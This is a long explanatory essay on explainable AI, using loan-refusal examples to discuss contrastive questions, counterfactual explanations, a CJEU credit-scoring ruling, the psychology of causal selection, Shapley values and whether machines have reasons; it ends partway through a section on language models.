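| Why did you refuse me this year but approve me last year? | €40,000, one missed payment | 0.1 | The income |

"Your income is too low" answers the question about last year but not the one about the neighbour, who earns the same. Both questions compare two real cases, so the lender can look up the data for each and see what differs. Miller calls such questions bi-factual and knew of no explainable AI research on them. He cites a study in which some intensive-care doctors wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, though not necessarily the same diagnosis.

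Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves. Merhout and Inclezan built a program that does roughly this for hospital schedules. A user can choose a question such as why a nurse, Howard, did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program then makes a new schedule in which Howard has to work that shift and reports the problems this causes. Here, another nurse, Yanni, would have to work the night shift although she prefers days.

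Merhout and Inclezan showed this answer to 12 people. Nine said it made sense without rereading, but five wanted more information. The program had stopped searching after a time limit and warned that other schedules might break different rules. One participant thought it should have listed all the reasons. A program can therefore identify the right foil and still give an answer that some people find incomplete.

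### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant may also have expected approval without thinking of a neighbour or of last year. There is then no existing second case to compare with, but one can be created by changing the application until the model approves it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what change would have led to approval, such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

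This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. It is easy to confuse with the foil, which is the different outcome itself, in this case approval. Miller points out that most computer methods for answering "Why not?" produce counterfactuals and don't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. People may have to work out that difference themselves.

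An explainer can find counterfactuals just by running the model on different inputs, so the lender does not have to publish the model's parameters or understand its neurons.

In the loan example, either of two changes would reverse the refusal. With one missed payment, the applicant would need an income of €37,500, which gives a score of 0 (0.04 × 37.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0). With no missed payments, an income of €30,000 would be enough, giving a score of 0.2.

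### Choosing the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change that produces the desired outcome. To find it, a program searches for the altered application x′ that minimises this quantity:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the real application, and f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one.
- y′ is the score that the altered application should reach, in this case 0.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applications.
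- λ sets how heavily the program penalises missing the target score.

The program raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose the distance to an application with an income of €37,500 is 0.75. At λ = 1, leaving the application unchanged gives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. This is less than 0.75, so the program changes nothing and the loan is still refused. At λ = 100, the penalty for leaving it unchanged is 9, so the program selects the application with the higher income. The lender also approves scores above 0, so the example penalizes only scores below 0.

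Everything then depends on how the program measures distance. It can't just add up the raw changes, because 7.5 thousand euros and 7,500 euros are the same amount but would give very different totals. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far people typically are from the median:

d(x, x′) = change in income / MAD of income + change in missed payments / MAD of missed payments

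Each change counts as positive, whether the variable rises or falls. For five past applicants with incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60, the median is 30. Their distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 30, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. If the same people missed 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 payments, the MAD of missed payments is 1.

With other past applicants, whose incomes were 22, 25, 30, 35 and 60, the MAD of income would be only 5. This changes which explanation the applicant gets:

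| Change to the application | Distance if the MAD of income is 10 | Distance if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €37,500 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| No missed payments | 1 | 1 |

The lender would cite income in one case and the missed payment in the other, although the model and the applicant are the same. The measure also fails if more than half of the past applicants never missed a payment, as is likely at a real lender. The MAD of missed payments is then zero, and the program can't divide by it.

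The search can also produce impossible values. If it can use fractions and the MAD of income is 10, the nearest change is to reduce the missed payments from 1 to 0.4, a distance of 0.6. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but some of the counterfactuals gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed it by running the search once for each permitted value of race and keeping the nearer result.

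Their distance measure adds up the changes, which favours changing a few variables a lot over changing everything a little. With a measure based on squared changes and no correction for scale, the program suggested raising one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD version, it left the grade averages unchanged and mainly changed the exam scores.

For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network treated them differently because of their race. For white students, the counterfactuals never involved changing race, although the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that although a counterfactual can be evidence that a model used race, the absence of race from a counterfactual is not evidence that the model ignored it. Similarly, an applicant whose counterfactual includes only income can't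 conclude that their postcode played no part.

Counterfactuals for images are less reliable. Searching for the nearest image with a different label is essentially searching for an adversarial example, and it can return changes people can't see. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would first need a way to limit the search to realistic images.

### Changes that a person can make

An applicant who wants to get a loan next time can act only on the counterfactual about income, because they may be able to earn €37,500 but can't go back and make the missed payment on time. A program that selects counterfactuals by distance alone might still choose the one about the missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals so that at least one is likely to be useful.

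Another approach is to remove the impossible changes before choosing one. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) does this for smart homes. In its example, Alice wants her living room dark and is surprised to find the lamp on. The lamp would have been off if it had been sunny or earlier in the day, or if the room had been empty. Alice can't control the weather or the time, so the program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, although she could only act on this by leaving the room she wanted to use.

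Trapp and colleagues asked 17 people to rank counterfactual explanations against ordinary causal ones in six situations and found no clear overall preference. People liked counterfactuals more when they could act on them and wanted to change something, and preferred causal explanations under time pressure. Participants also found the causal explanations much easier to read. They were personal contacts of the researchers, so the findings are only a rough guide.

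A fact that a person cannot change can still be the most useful one for challenging a decision. If the lender's record of a missed payment is wrong, the applicant can have it corrected and get the loan without earning more. An applicant who was told only about income would not know to do this. The lender therefore needs to know what the applicant plans to do with the answer, as well as which outcome they expected.

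Even a change that someone can make may not have the predicted effect. Wachter and colleagues' method treats the variables as independent, assuming that changing one leaves the others the same. But an applicant who earns more by changing jobs also resets their time in the current job to zero, which could lower their score if the model uses that variable. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

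### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual can give a range instead of a single value. The lender could say that it would have approved an applicant with one missed payment and any income from €38,000 to €45,000. The range gives the applicant more than one income to aim for and shows a little more of how the model behaves.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanations, and another got scores for how much each input variable had contributed to the model's prediction. The other two groups got counterfactuals, which described changes to the house that would make the model predict €50,000 less. One of these groups saw the changes as single values, and the other saw them as ranges.

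The experiment had three parts:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The groups with single values and with scores did not.
2. In another 20 trials, they saw only the house and had to guess both the true price and the model's prediction. There were no significant differences between the groups.
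3. In 30 final trials, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The group with ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared in trials that hid three of the ten facts about the house.

Röber and colleagues' results are weaker than their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior. Only ranges did significantly better than giving no explanation, and the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. In the first part, single values came close to beating no explanation, with a p-value of 0.079 against the usual limit of 0.05. None of the explanations helped people predict the model's output, which is the most direct test of whether they understood the model.

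The design may have put all the counterfactuals at a disadvantage. Participants in both counterfactual groups were told why the model did not predict €50,000 less, whether or not they had wondered about it. This might have been useful to someone who thought the house looked expensive, but it was the wrong foil for someone who had expected a higher price.

### What the EU court accepts

Before the Austrian phone customer's case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, she had received some information about her credit score. According to the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The agency had also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the difference.

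An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

The EU court instead held that she is entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. But the agency can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

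The judges discussed counterfactuals in a single paragraph, where they said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2017, presenting counterfactuals partly as a way around the lack of a legally binding right to explanation in the EU's data protection law. The judges have now ruled that the law does contain such a right.

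However, the judges left the decision to the Austrian court and did not say that one counterfactual is always enough. They also required that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. An applicant told only "With an income of €37,500, we would have approved you" could not tell that the missed payment had counted. A lender would be more likely to comply if it listed the data it used and gave a counterfactual for each variable that could have changed the result by itself.

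The word "actually" also matters. The judges said the agency must explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given the customer. A counterfactual calculated from a different scoring method would not meet that requirement, however clear it was.

Companies can't avoid this by calling their model a trade secret. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases, but the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

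## Choosing a few causes out of many

Suppose a lender refuses a loan only if the applicant has a low income and has also missed a payment. An applicant who meets both conditions but expected approval asks why the loan was refused. Changing either condition would have led to approval, so knowing that approval is the foil doesn't narrow down the causes. The explainer still has to choose which to mention, and with most models there are far more than two possible causes.

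Psychologists call this choice causal selection. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, distinguish it from causal inference, working out what the causes were. When a forest burns after a lightning strike, people know the fire also needed oxygen, but they say the lightning caused it.

### Unusual causes

Even a simple event has a long causal history. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident for an experiment, and Miller mentions that another psychologist counted over 20 events and 30 causes in it. A truck hits and kills a Mr Jones on his way home. In one version he has taken an unusual route, and in another he has left a little early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence that began "if only". In their answers, they tended to undo whatever Mr Jones had done differently that day, even though the teenager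 driving the truck was on drugs. Participants who imagined being the teenager's relatives more often undid something the teenager had done.

Hilton and Slugoski built a theory on this tendency, proposing that explainers leave out whatever they think the listener considers normal. "Faulty seals" seems a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than "oxygen in the atmosphere" because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, while faulty seals are unusual.

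People also favour causes that somebody controlled. In another experiment, a Mr Bianchi gets home too late to save his wife. He was delayed by a stop at a bar and by three things outside his control, including heavy traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo the stop at the bar, whether or not it was unusual for him.

### The pen study

A cause can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) separates the two with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

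Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. Both had acted typically and contributed equally to the shortage, so rarity can't explain the difference.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-ups. When the rules allowed professors to take pens, participants were less inclined to name the professor as the cause. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, so the assistant's action was the rare one, but participants still tended to pick the professor. A study of abortion and euthanasia found that people with opposing moral views also disagreed about what the people involved had caused.

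Researchers disagree about the reason. *The good, the bad, and the timely* describes a dispute over whether only the broken rule matters or the bad result matters too. Others suspect participants simply want to blame someone, or that they take "Who caused it?" to mean "Who is responsible?"

### When either cause is enough

Icard and colleagues tested some of these ideas. The receptionist had a problem only because both people took a pen. If participants mainly want to blame the rule-breaker, they should do so just as readily when either person's action alone would have caused the problem.

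In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. For some participants the detector needed two people to set it off, and for others it needed only one. Billy either had permission to be there or did not. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the detector to go off. A second experiment replaced the broken rules with unlikely events. The average ratings, over four stories in each experiment, were:

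| The cause that participants rated | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Kept to the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Was unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Was likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The preference for the abnormal cause reversed when either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome. Participants rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke a rule, which a wish to blame the rule-breaker doesn't explain. That wish may still play some part, because the preference for the rule-breaker was weaker in the one story with a good outcome.

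Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a formula:

strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

- P(C) is how readily people imagine the cause C happening. It is higher for things that are common or permitted.
- Necessity is the probability that the outcome would have failed to occur without C, with everything else as it was.
- Sufficiency is the probability that C would produce the outcome if the other circumstances could vary.

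When the outcome needs both C and another cause A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). Necessity gets more weight the less readily people imagine C, so an abnormal cause scores higher. When either cause alone is enough, the sufficiency of C is 1 and its necessity is 0, because A would have produced the outcome anyway. The strength of C is then P(C), so an abnormal cause scores lower.

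Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested another consequence of the formula on about 4,000 people. When an outcome needs both causes, people should rate a cause higher if it breaks a rule, and the increase should be larger if the other cause breaks a rule too. They found this pattern with moral rules and with rules about how organs and machine parts should work.

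The same preferences make sense if explanations are meant to be useful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) considers which of two causes, one usual and one unusual, a speaker should mention to a listener who wants to control an outcome. It concludes that the speaker should mention the unusual cause when the outcome needs both, and the usual one when either is enough.

### Necessity, sufficiency and robustness

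Philosophers had argued for necessity and sufficiency as criteria well before these experiments. Lipton argued for necessity, which Miller illustrates with a beetle whose wings grow unusually long if it has either of two mutations, but only at certain temperatures. The temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, since the wings could have grown long with the other mutation instead, but not without the right temperature. Woodward argued that people also prefer a sufficient cause, one that produces the effect alone. A third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than a mutation and a temperature together.

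A robust cause is one that would still have produced the outcome if circumstances had been somewhat different. Icard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than 2, as they do in 35 of 36 rolls. In another version, the dice must total more than 11, as they do in only one roll in 36. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12, so he wins in both versions. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he had needed the 12. The coin was necessary in both versions, but under the stricter rule, heads would not have produced a win with any other total.

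Konuk and colleagues found that people don't always rate the rarest cause as the most important, even when no single cause is enough to produce the outcome. Their participants watched a player draw a coloured ball from each of three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player needed two coloured balls to win. Participants rated the draw from the 50% urn as the most important and the other two about equally.

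Participants also rated pairs of draws, and gave the highest rating to the 50% and 95% urns together. If they had judged each pair by averaging its members, the pair of 5% and 50% urns should have been rated just as highly. Konuk and colleagues conclude that people judge a combination of causes as a unit. Most wins in this game come from the 50% and 95% urns, so that pair's success best matches the player's.

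### Simplicity, breadth and coherence

In all these experiments, people knew which causes were at work. An applicant who reads the lender's refusal letter doesn't know what caused the decision, but still has to judge whether the explanation is good.

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people prefer explanations that cite few causes, account for many facts, and cohere with what they already believe. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to the combination of a stomach virus, mononucleosis and giving up exercise. They also preferred explanations that covered more of her symptoms.

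People might prefer pregnancy to three separate problems as an explanation only because it is more probable. To test this, Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, invented diseases whose frequencies she could control. An alien called Treda has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% said the single disease was the most satisfying explanation.

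Lombrozo then told 144 other participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Some were told that 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, and that 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien was therefore about ten times as likely to have both of the other diseases as to have the single one, but 39% of them still chose the single disease. Across all the frequencies she tried, participants behaved as if the simpler explanation had been about four times as likely before the frequencies were taken into account.

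The preference also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, participants who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

Participants chose the simple explanation much less often when they didn't have to work out the probability of having both of the other diseases. With one set of frequencies, 61% had chosen the single disease, but only 17% did when Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had both of the others. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share only to 46%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

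Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, traced part of the preference for simpler explanations to people ignoring the probability that other causes are absent. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease causes both, two others cause one each, and each disease is independently present in 80% of patients. The probability of having only the first disease is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%, and the probability of having only the other two is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. People who ignore the absent diseases compare 80% with 64% and pick the less likely explanation. In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to ignore absent causes even when the explanations listed them as absent. They did so less when an absence was needed to produce the symptoms.

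People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that among 544 adults the preference for simplicity was strong when there were two independent effects to explain, modest for a single effect with two jointly sufficient causes, and reversed under another arrangement of causes. Miller also cites a study in which people thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" was a more likely reason for his going to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", even though the longer reason includes the shorter one and so can't be more likely.

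A lender can run its model to find out whether one condition or two produced a refusal, so it doesn't need to treat simplicity as evidence. The applicant usually can't run the model, and will probably find a letter that gives one cause convincing even if there were two. Coherence adds to the problem, because an applicant who already believes that lenders care mostly about income will accept "your income" more easily than a less expected reason, whichever is true.

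### Probabilities without a cause

Miller argues that statistics rarely satisfy people as explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students scored around 50%. She would learn more from hearing why most students scored that, and more still from hearing where she lost her own marks.

He takes another example from Josephson and Josephson, in which every ball in a bag is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" doesn't explain why a particular ball is red. It may be red because somebody painted it. But the same sentence is a good answer to "Why did we draw a red ball?", because the contents of the bag caused that result.

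This exception covers many questions about machine learning. "People who miss payments default more often" doesn't explain why any one borrower defaults, but it can explain why a model gives a low score to a borrower who has missed payments, because the model learned from records with that pattern. Miller's imaginary program for identifying arthropods also explains its output with a statistic that is a cause of that output. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider".

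Miller bases his case against statistics largely on examples like these, though he also cites studies in which people judged explanations more by usefulness and relevance than by probability. Lombrozo's last experiment shows that numbers can matter a great deal when people are deciding which of two explanations is true. Numbers help less when someone accepts the facts and wants to know what caused them.

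### Scoring every input

Most software for explaining models uses input attribution (usually called feature attribution), which scores every input variable for its contribution to the output rather than picking out one or two causes. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) names LIME and SHAP as popular methods. LIME fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the complex model's behaviour around one case and uses the weights as scores. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

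To calculate Shapley values for a refusal, a program starts with a baseline application and puts in the applicant's real values one at a time. It records how much each one changes the output, repeats this for every possible order, and takes the average. The formula for variable i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of input variables.
- S is a group of variables that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of variables in it. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
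- v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's real values and the others have baseline values. S ∪ {i} is the same group with i added.
- The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1, and 0! is 1.

For the lender that refuses people only if they have both a low income and a missed payment, let 1 mean refusal and 0 mean approval. The baseline sets each condition to its harmless value, which here means a good income and no missed payments.

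| Order | Change from low income | Change from missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each condition receives 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, which is 1 here. The calculation becomes very long when there are many variables. The 46 variables in the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues form about 70 trillion groups, so programs usually estimate the scores or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

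### The same refusal in two accounts

Now suppose that 60% of applicants have a low income, 3% have missed a payment, and the two are independent. Using these shares for P(C), the formula of Icard and colleagues gives:

- missed payment: 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.988
- low income: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.418

People would therefore tend to cite the missed payment. The Shapley values disagree partly because of the baseline. Instead of using a harmless application as the baseline, a program can average the model's output over typical applicants. With nothing filled in, the average is 0.018, the share of applicants whom the lender refuses. It is 0.03 if the program fills in only the low income, 0.6 if it fills in only the missed payment, and 1 if it fills in both. The missed payment now receives a Shapley value of 0.78 and the low income 0.21, much closer to what people would say.

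The agreement disappears if the lender refuses anyone who meets either condition:

| Rule for refusal | Shapley values, harmless baseline | Shapley values, typical applicants | Strength by the formula of Icard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | income 0.5, payment 0.5 | income 0.21, payment 0.78 | income 0.42, payment 0.99 |
| Either condition | income 0.5, payment 0.5 | income 0.19, payment 0.19 | income 0.60, payment 0.03 |

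With the harmless baseline, the Shapley values are the same for both rules. An applicant who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether she needs to fix just one problem or both.

The equal scores help an auditor see which data affected a decision, because they don't play down a condition that many people meet. "You missed a payment" is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what set her apart from the many people on low incomes who got loans, or who wants to check the lender's records. If she plans to apply again, her income may be the only condition she can change.

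The choice of cause also affects what she concludes about other people. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how the causes combine infer from an explanation how normal the cited cause was. An applicant who knows that the lender rejects a loan only when both conditions hold, and who hears only "your income was low", may think that few applicants earn so little.

An explainer can cite more than one cause. The lender refuses people exactly when they have both a low income and a missed payment, so the combination is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Since people can judge a pair of causes as a unit, "your low income together with a missed payment" may be the best short answer.

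### Building human criteria into software

Several groups have tried to make programs select causes as people do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a program that rewinds a scene to before the action being explained and simulates many ways events could have gone. It then fits a readable model to the simulations to find which factors predict the action. This resembles how Konuk and colleagues think people select causes, by imagining many alternatives and noticing what the outcome depends on.

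*Selective Explanations* (2023) proposes three goals for selection: relevance, abnormality and changeability. The program learns from the user, or from a panel of similar people, which inputs they would consider relevant or surprising. It might then show someone who wants to predict whether a review is positive only the words the model used that people also consider relevant. Someone looking for faults in the model would see the words it unexpectedly relied on.

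Swamy and colleagues wrote selection theories into instructions for a language model. They began with a network that predicted whether students would pass an online course from their activity in the first five weeks. Methods such as LIME identified the important input variables, and the language model chose among them. The instructions based on Hilton and Slugoski's theory, for example, told it to prefer causes that were abnormal, recent and under the student's control. In a study, 114 university students preferred the resulting explanations to standard ones 89.52% of the time.

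That figure doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, because another set of instructions turned the selected causes into short advice on what to do next, and the students may have liked the advice.

Other results are less favourable to short explanations. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) compared a full account of a robot's plan with one that covered only the critical moments. Of the users, 57.7% chose the full account and 26.3% chose the selective one.

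Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds of explanation in written scenarios that included a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. One kind listed all the causes. Others, the contrastive explanations, gave only what distinguished the person's case from that of someone with the opposite outcome, or from the person's own earlier situation. Overall, contrastive explanations were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand. People's ratings depended on the setting, their own characteristics and how much mental effort the explanation took. A program with one fixed rule for selecting causes will therefore suit some people badly.

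### Causes that selection hides

A preference for unusual causes can hide a common one that matters more. Suppose a lender's model refuses people only if they have missed a payment and live in certain postcodes, where 90% of its applicants live. Icard and colleagues' formula gives the missed payment a strength of 0.997 and the postcode 0.127. A program that used this formula to choose a cause would tell every refused applicant about the missed payment. That explanation would be true, but it would omit the fact that people in other postcodes with the same payment record got their loans.

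Shapley values don't always prevent this. With typical applicants as the baseline, the postcode receives only 0.05, and it would receive exactly 0 if every applicant lived in those postcodes. If the baseline uses harmless postcodes instead, it receives 0.5, but someone has to decide in advance which postcodes count as harmless.

Miller also cites Cimpian and Salomon, who argue that people explain things by their inherent properties more readily than by outside circumstances. When asked why they find spiders scary, people mention the legs and not their parents' fear of spiders. This habit favours the lender, because an applicant may look for a fault in her own finances before she thinks of the model's design.

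When people select causes, they can catch a common one that breaks a rule, which a count of frequencies would miss. Participants in the pen studies blamed the professor even when professors always took pens, because the rule mattered more to them than the frequency. People who think it wrong to judge applicants by postcode would probably cite the postcode, however common it was. But a missed payment breaks a rule too, and the abortion and euthanasia study suggests that people with different values will pick different causes, so the lender's staff and the applicant may disagree about whether the postcode or the missed payment belongs in the letter.

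Defenders of selection can reply that the right cause depends on the purpose. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts two possible purposes of causal judgments. People should favour robust causes if the purpose is to find relationships that also hold in other circumstances, and abnormal causes if it is to find something worth changing. A loan applicant and a regulator looking for discrimination have different purposes, so the same program could show the applicant the missed payment and the regulator the postcode.

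The lender could also supply the omitted causes to anyone who asks, and there is some evidence that people do ask. In a study of song recommendations that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues found that people liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. But Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants tended to overlook absent causes even when the text mentioned those causes. An applicant who has received one convincing reason may not suspect a second. If the letter also lists the other data the model used, she at least knows she can ask about her postcode.

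## Fitting the explanation to the listener

After choosing which causes to mention, a lender must decide how to word them. "The model decided you were a risk" and "a missed payment took your score below the cut-off" can describe the same refusal, but the first makes the model sound like a person. The better wording depends partly on how people normally explain behaviour and partly on what the listener already knows and wants to do.

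### Reasons and causes

Older theories in psychology sorted explanations of behaviour by whether they cited the person or the situation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, test those theories against one that divides explanations differently. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, describes the framework behind it, which guides how people notice, explain and control behaviour. Its main distinction is between intentional and unintentional behaviour. People explain a stumble by plain causes, but they have three ways of explaining something that a person meant to do. A delivery robot can illustrate all four kinds of explanation:

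| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs, desires and valuings (likes and dislikes) on which the agent acted | The robot took a side street because its goal was to deliver a parcel, its map marked the main road as closed, and it ranks quiet streets above busy ones |
| Background of a reason | Whatever gave the agent those reasons, such as personality, mood or culture | Its builders designed it to avoid crowds |
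| Enabling factor | What allowed the action to succeed | It got into the building because the door was open |
| Cause | What produced something unintentional | It slid into a hedge because the pavement was icy |

Knobe and Malle separate the first two kinds with the example of Jessie, who punished her son for breaking a window. Her reason is that he broke the window, because she acted on that thought. An observer might say she punished him because she is a tyrant. This may be true, but Jessie would never have thought, "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son."

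The line between background and a valuing is harder to draw for machines. When a planning program picks the cheapest plan, Miller counts "it cost less" as background, because minimising cost is a fixed trait of the program, much like a personality. But the program also compares costs when it chooses, so one could equally call "it cost less" a valuing.

People rarely give all the reasons for an action. Miller describes work by Kashima and colleagues in which people preferred to cite desires and leave out beliefs that the listener could work out. Broekens and colleagues found something similar when they tested explanations from programs with explicit goals. People preferred to hear the goal if a single action was enough to reach it. If the action was part of a longer sequence, they also valued hearing what the program would do next.

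The wording of a reason also signals whether the explainer shares the belief behind it. Miller gives two answers to why a woman went back into her house. "The key is still in the house" suggests that the speaker shares her belief, while "she thinks the key is still in the house" doesn't indicate whether the speaker does. A lender that writes "you missed a payment" also vouches for the fact. If the lender knows this only from a credit agency, "the agency's records show a missed payment" is more accurate and tells the applicant whose records to check.

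### Whether machines have reasons

In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. When asked to describe it, the viewers attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to the shapes. Miller takes this as support for explaining AI in the same terms.

In a study of self-driving cars by Albrecht, Quillien and Lucas (2024), 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) describes a second study, in which participants judged explanations that cited a purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to cite a purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

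But neither experiment shows that a machine has goals. The triangles had none, so Heider and Simmel's result is also evidence that people attribute goals too freely. A better test comes from Heider's later observation that someone who fails to get what they want one way will try another. In Lombrozo's example, Romeo would climb a wall or knock it down to reach Juliet, but iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall.

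Planning agents often pass this test. If the main road is closed, the delivery robot finds another route to the same address. Its program contains an explicit goal and a map that stand in for a desire and beliefs, so "It took the side street to deliver the parcel" is close to a literal description of the program. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent works the same way.

A credit model fails the test because it calculates a score and stops. If an applicant's income is missing, it does not look for other evidence of whether she will repay. Accurate prediction was the aim of the people who trained the model, and the finished model would go on producing scores even if every one of them were wrong. It also has no separate record of beliefs about the applicant, only numbers that it multiplies and adds.

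There is a philosophical defence of using mental terms even here. To judge whether a decision was justified, people ask what it was for and what information it was based on, and an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires answers both questions. On this view, the model doesn't need real beliefs, as long as the explanation also matches how the model behaves in other cases.

The lender can get the same benefit without attributing anything to the model, because the lender has reasons of its own. It wants to avoid losses, it believes that low scores predict default, and it chose the cut-off. People naturally use such reasons to explain what organised groups do. O'Laughlin and Malle found that participants tended to explain a group of friends' trip to a shop by what the friends wanted, but explained unconnected customers' visits by background factors such as a sale. A refusal letter can therefore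 give causes for the score and reasons for the policy: "A missed payment lowered your score, and we don't lend below this score because too many of those loans go unpaid."

This wording also makes clear who is responsible. "The model decided" suggests that the software weighed up the applicant's case, and it leaves out the people who chose the data and the cut-off. It may also lead her to see intentions where there are none. In an experiment by Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who started a profitable program and said he didn't care that it would harm the environment. Of the participants, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when the program helped the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. An applicant who learns that a model "decided" against people in her postcode might similarly conclude that it meant to harm them, when the useful question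 is why the lender let it use postcodes.

### Language models

Language models are a harder case because they themselves talk about beliefs and goals. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against taking such talk at face value. He argues that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is the right answer to both questions, although the second is about text rather than the Moon.

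The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. For example, considering what a chatbot "knows" is usually a good way to predict how it will answer a geography question.

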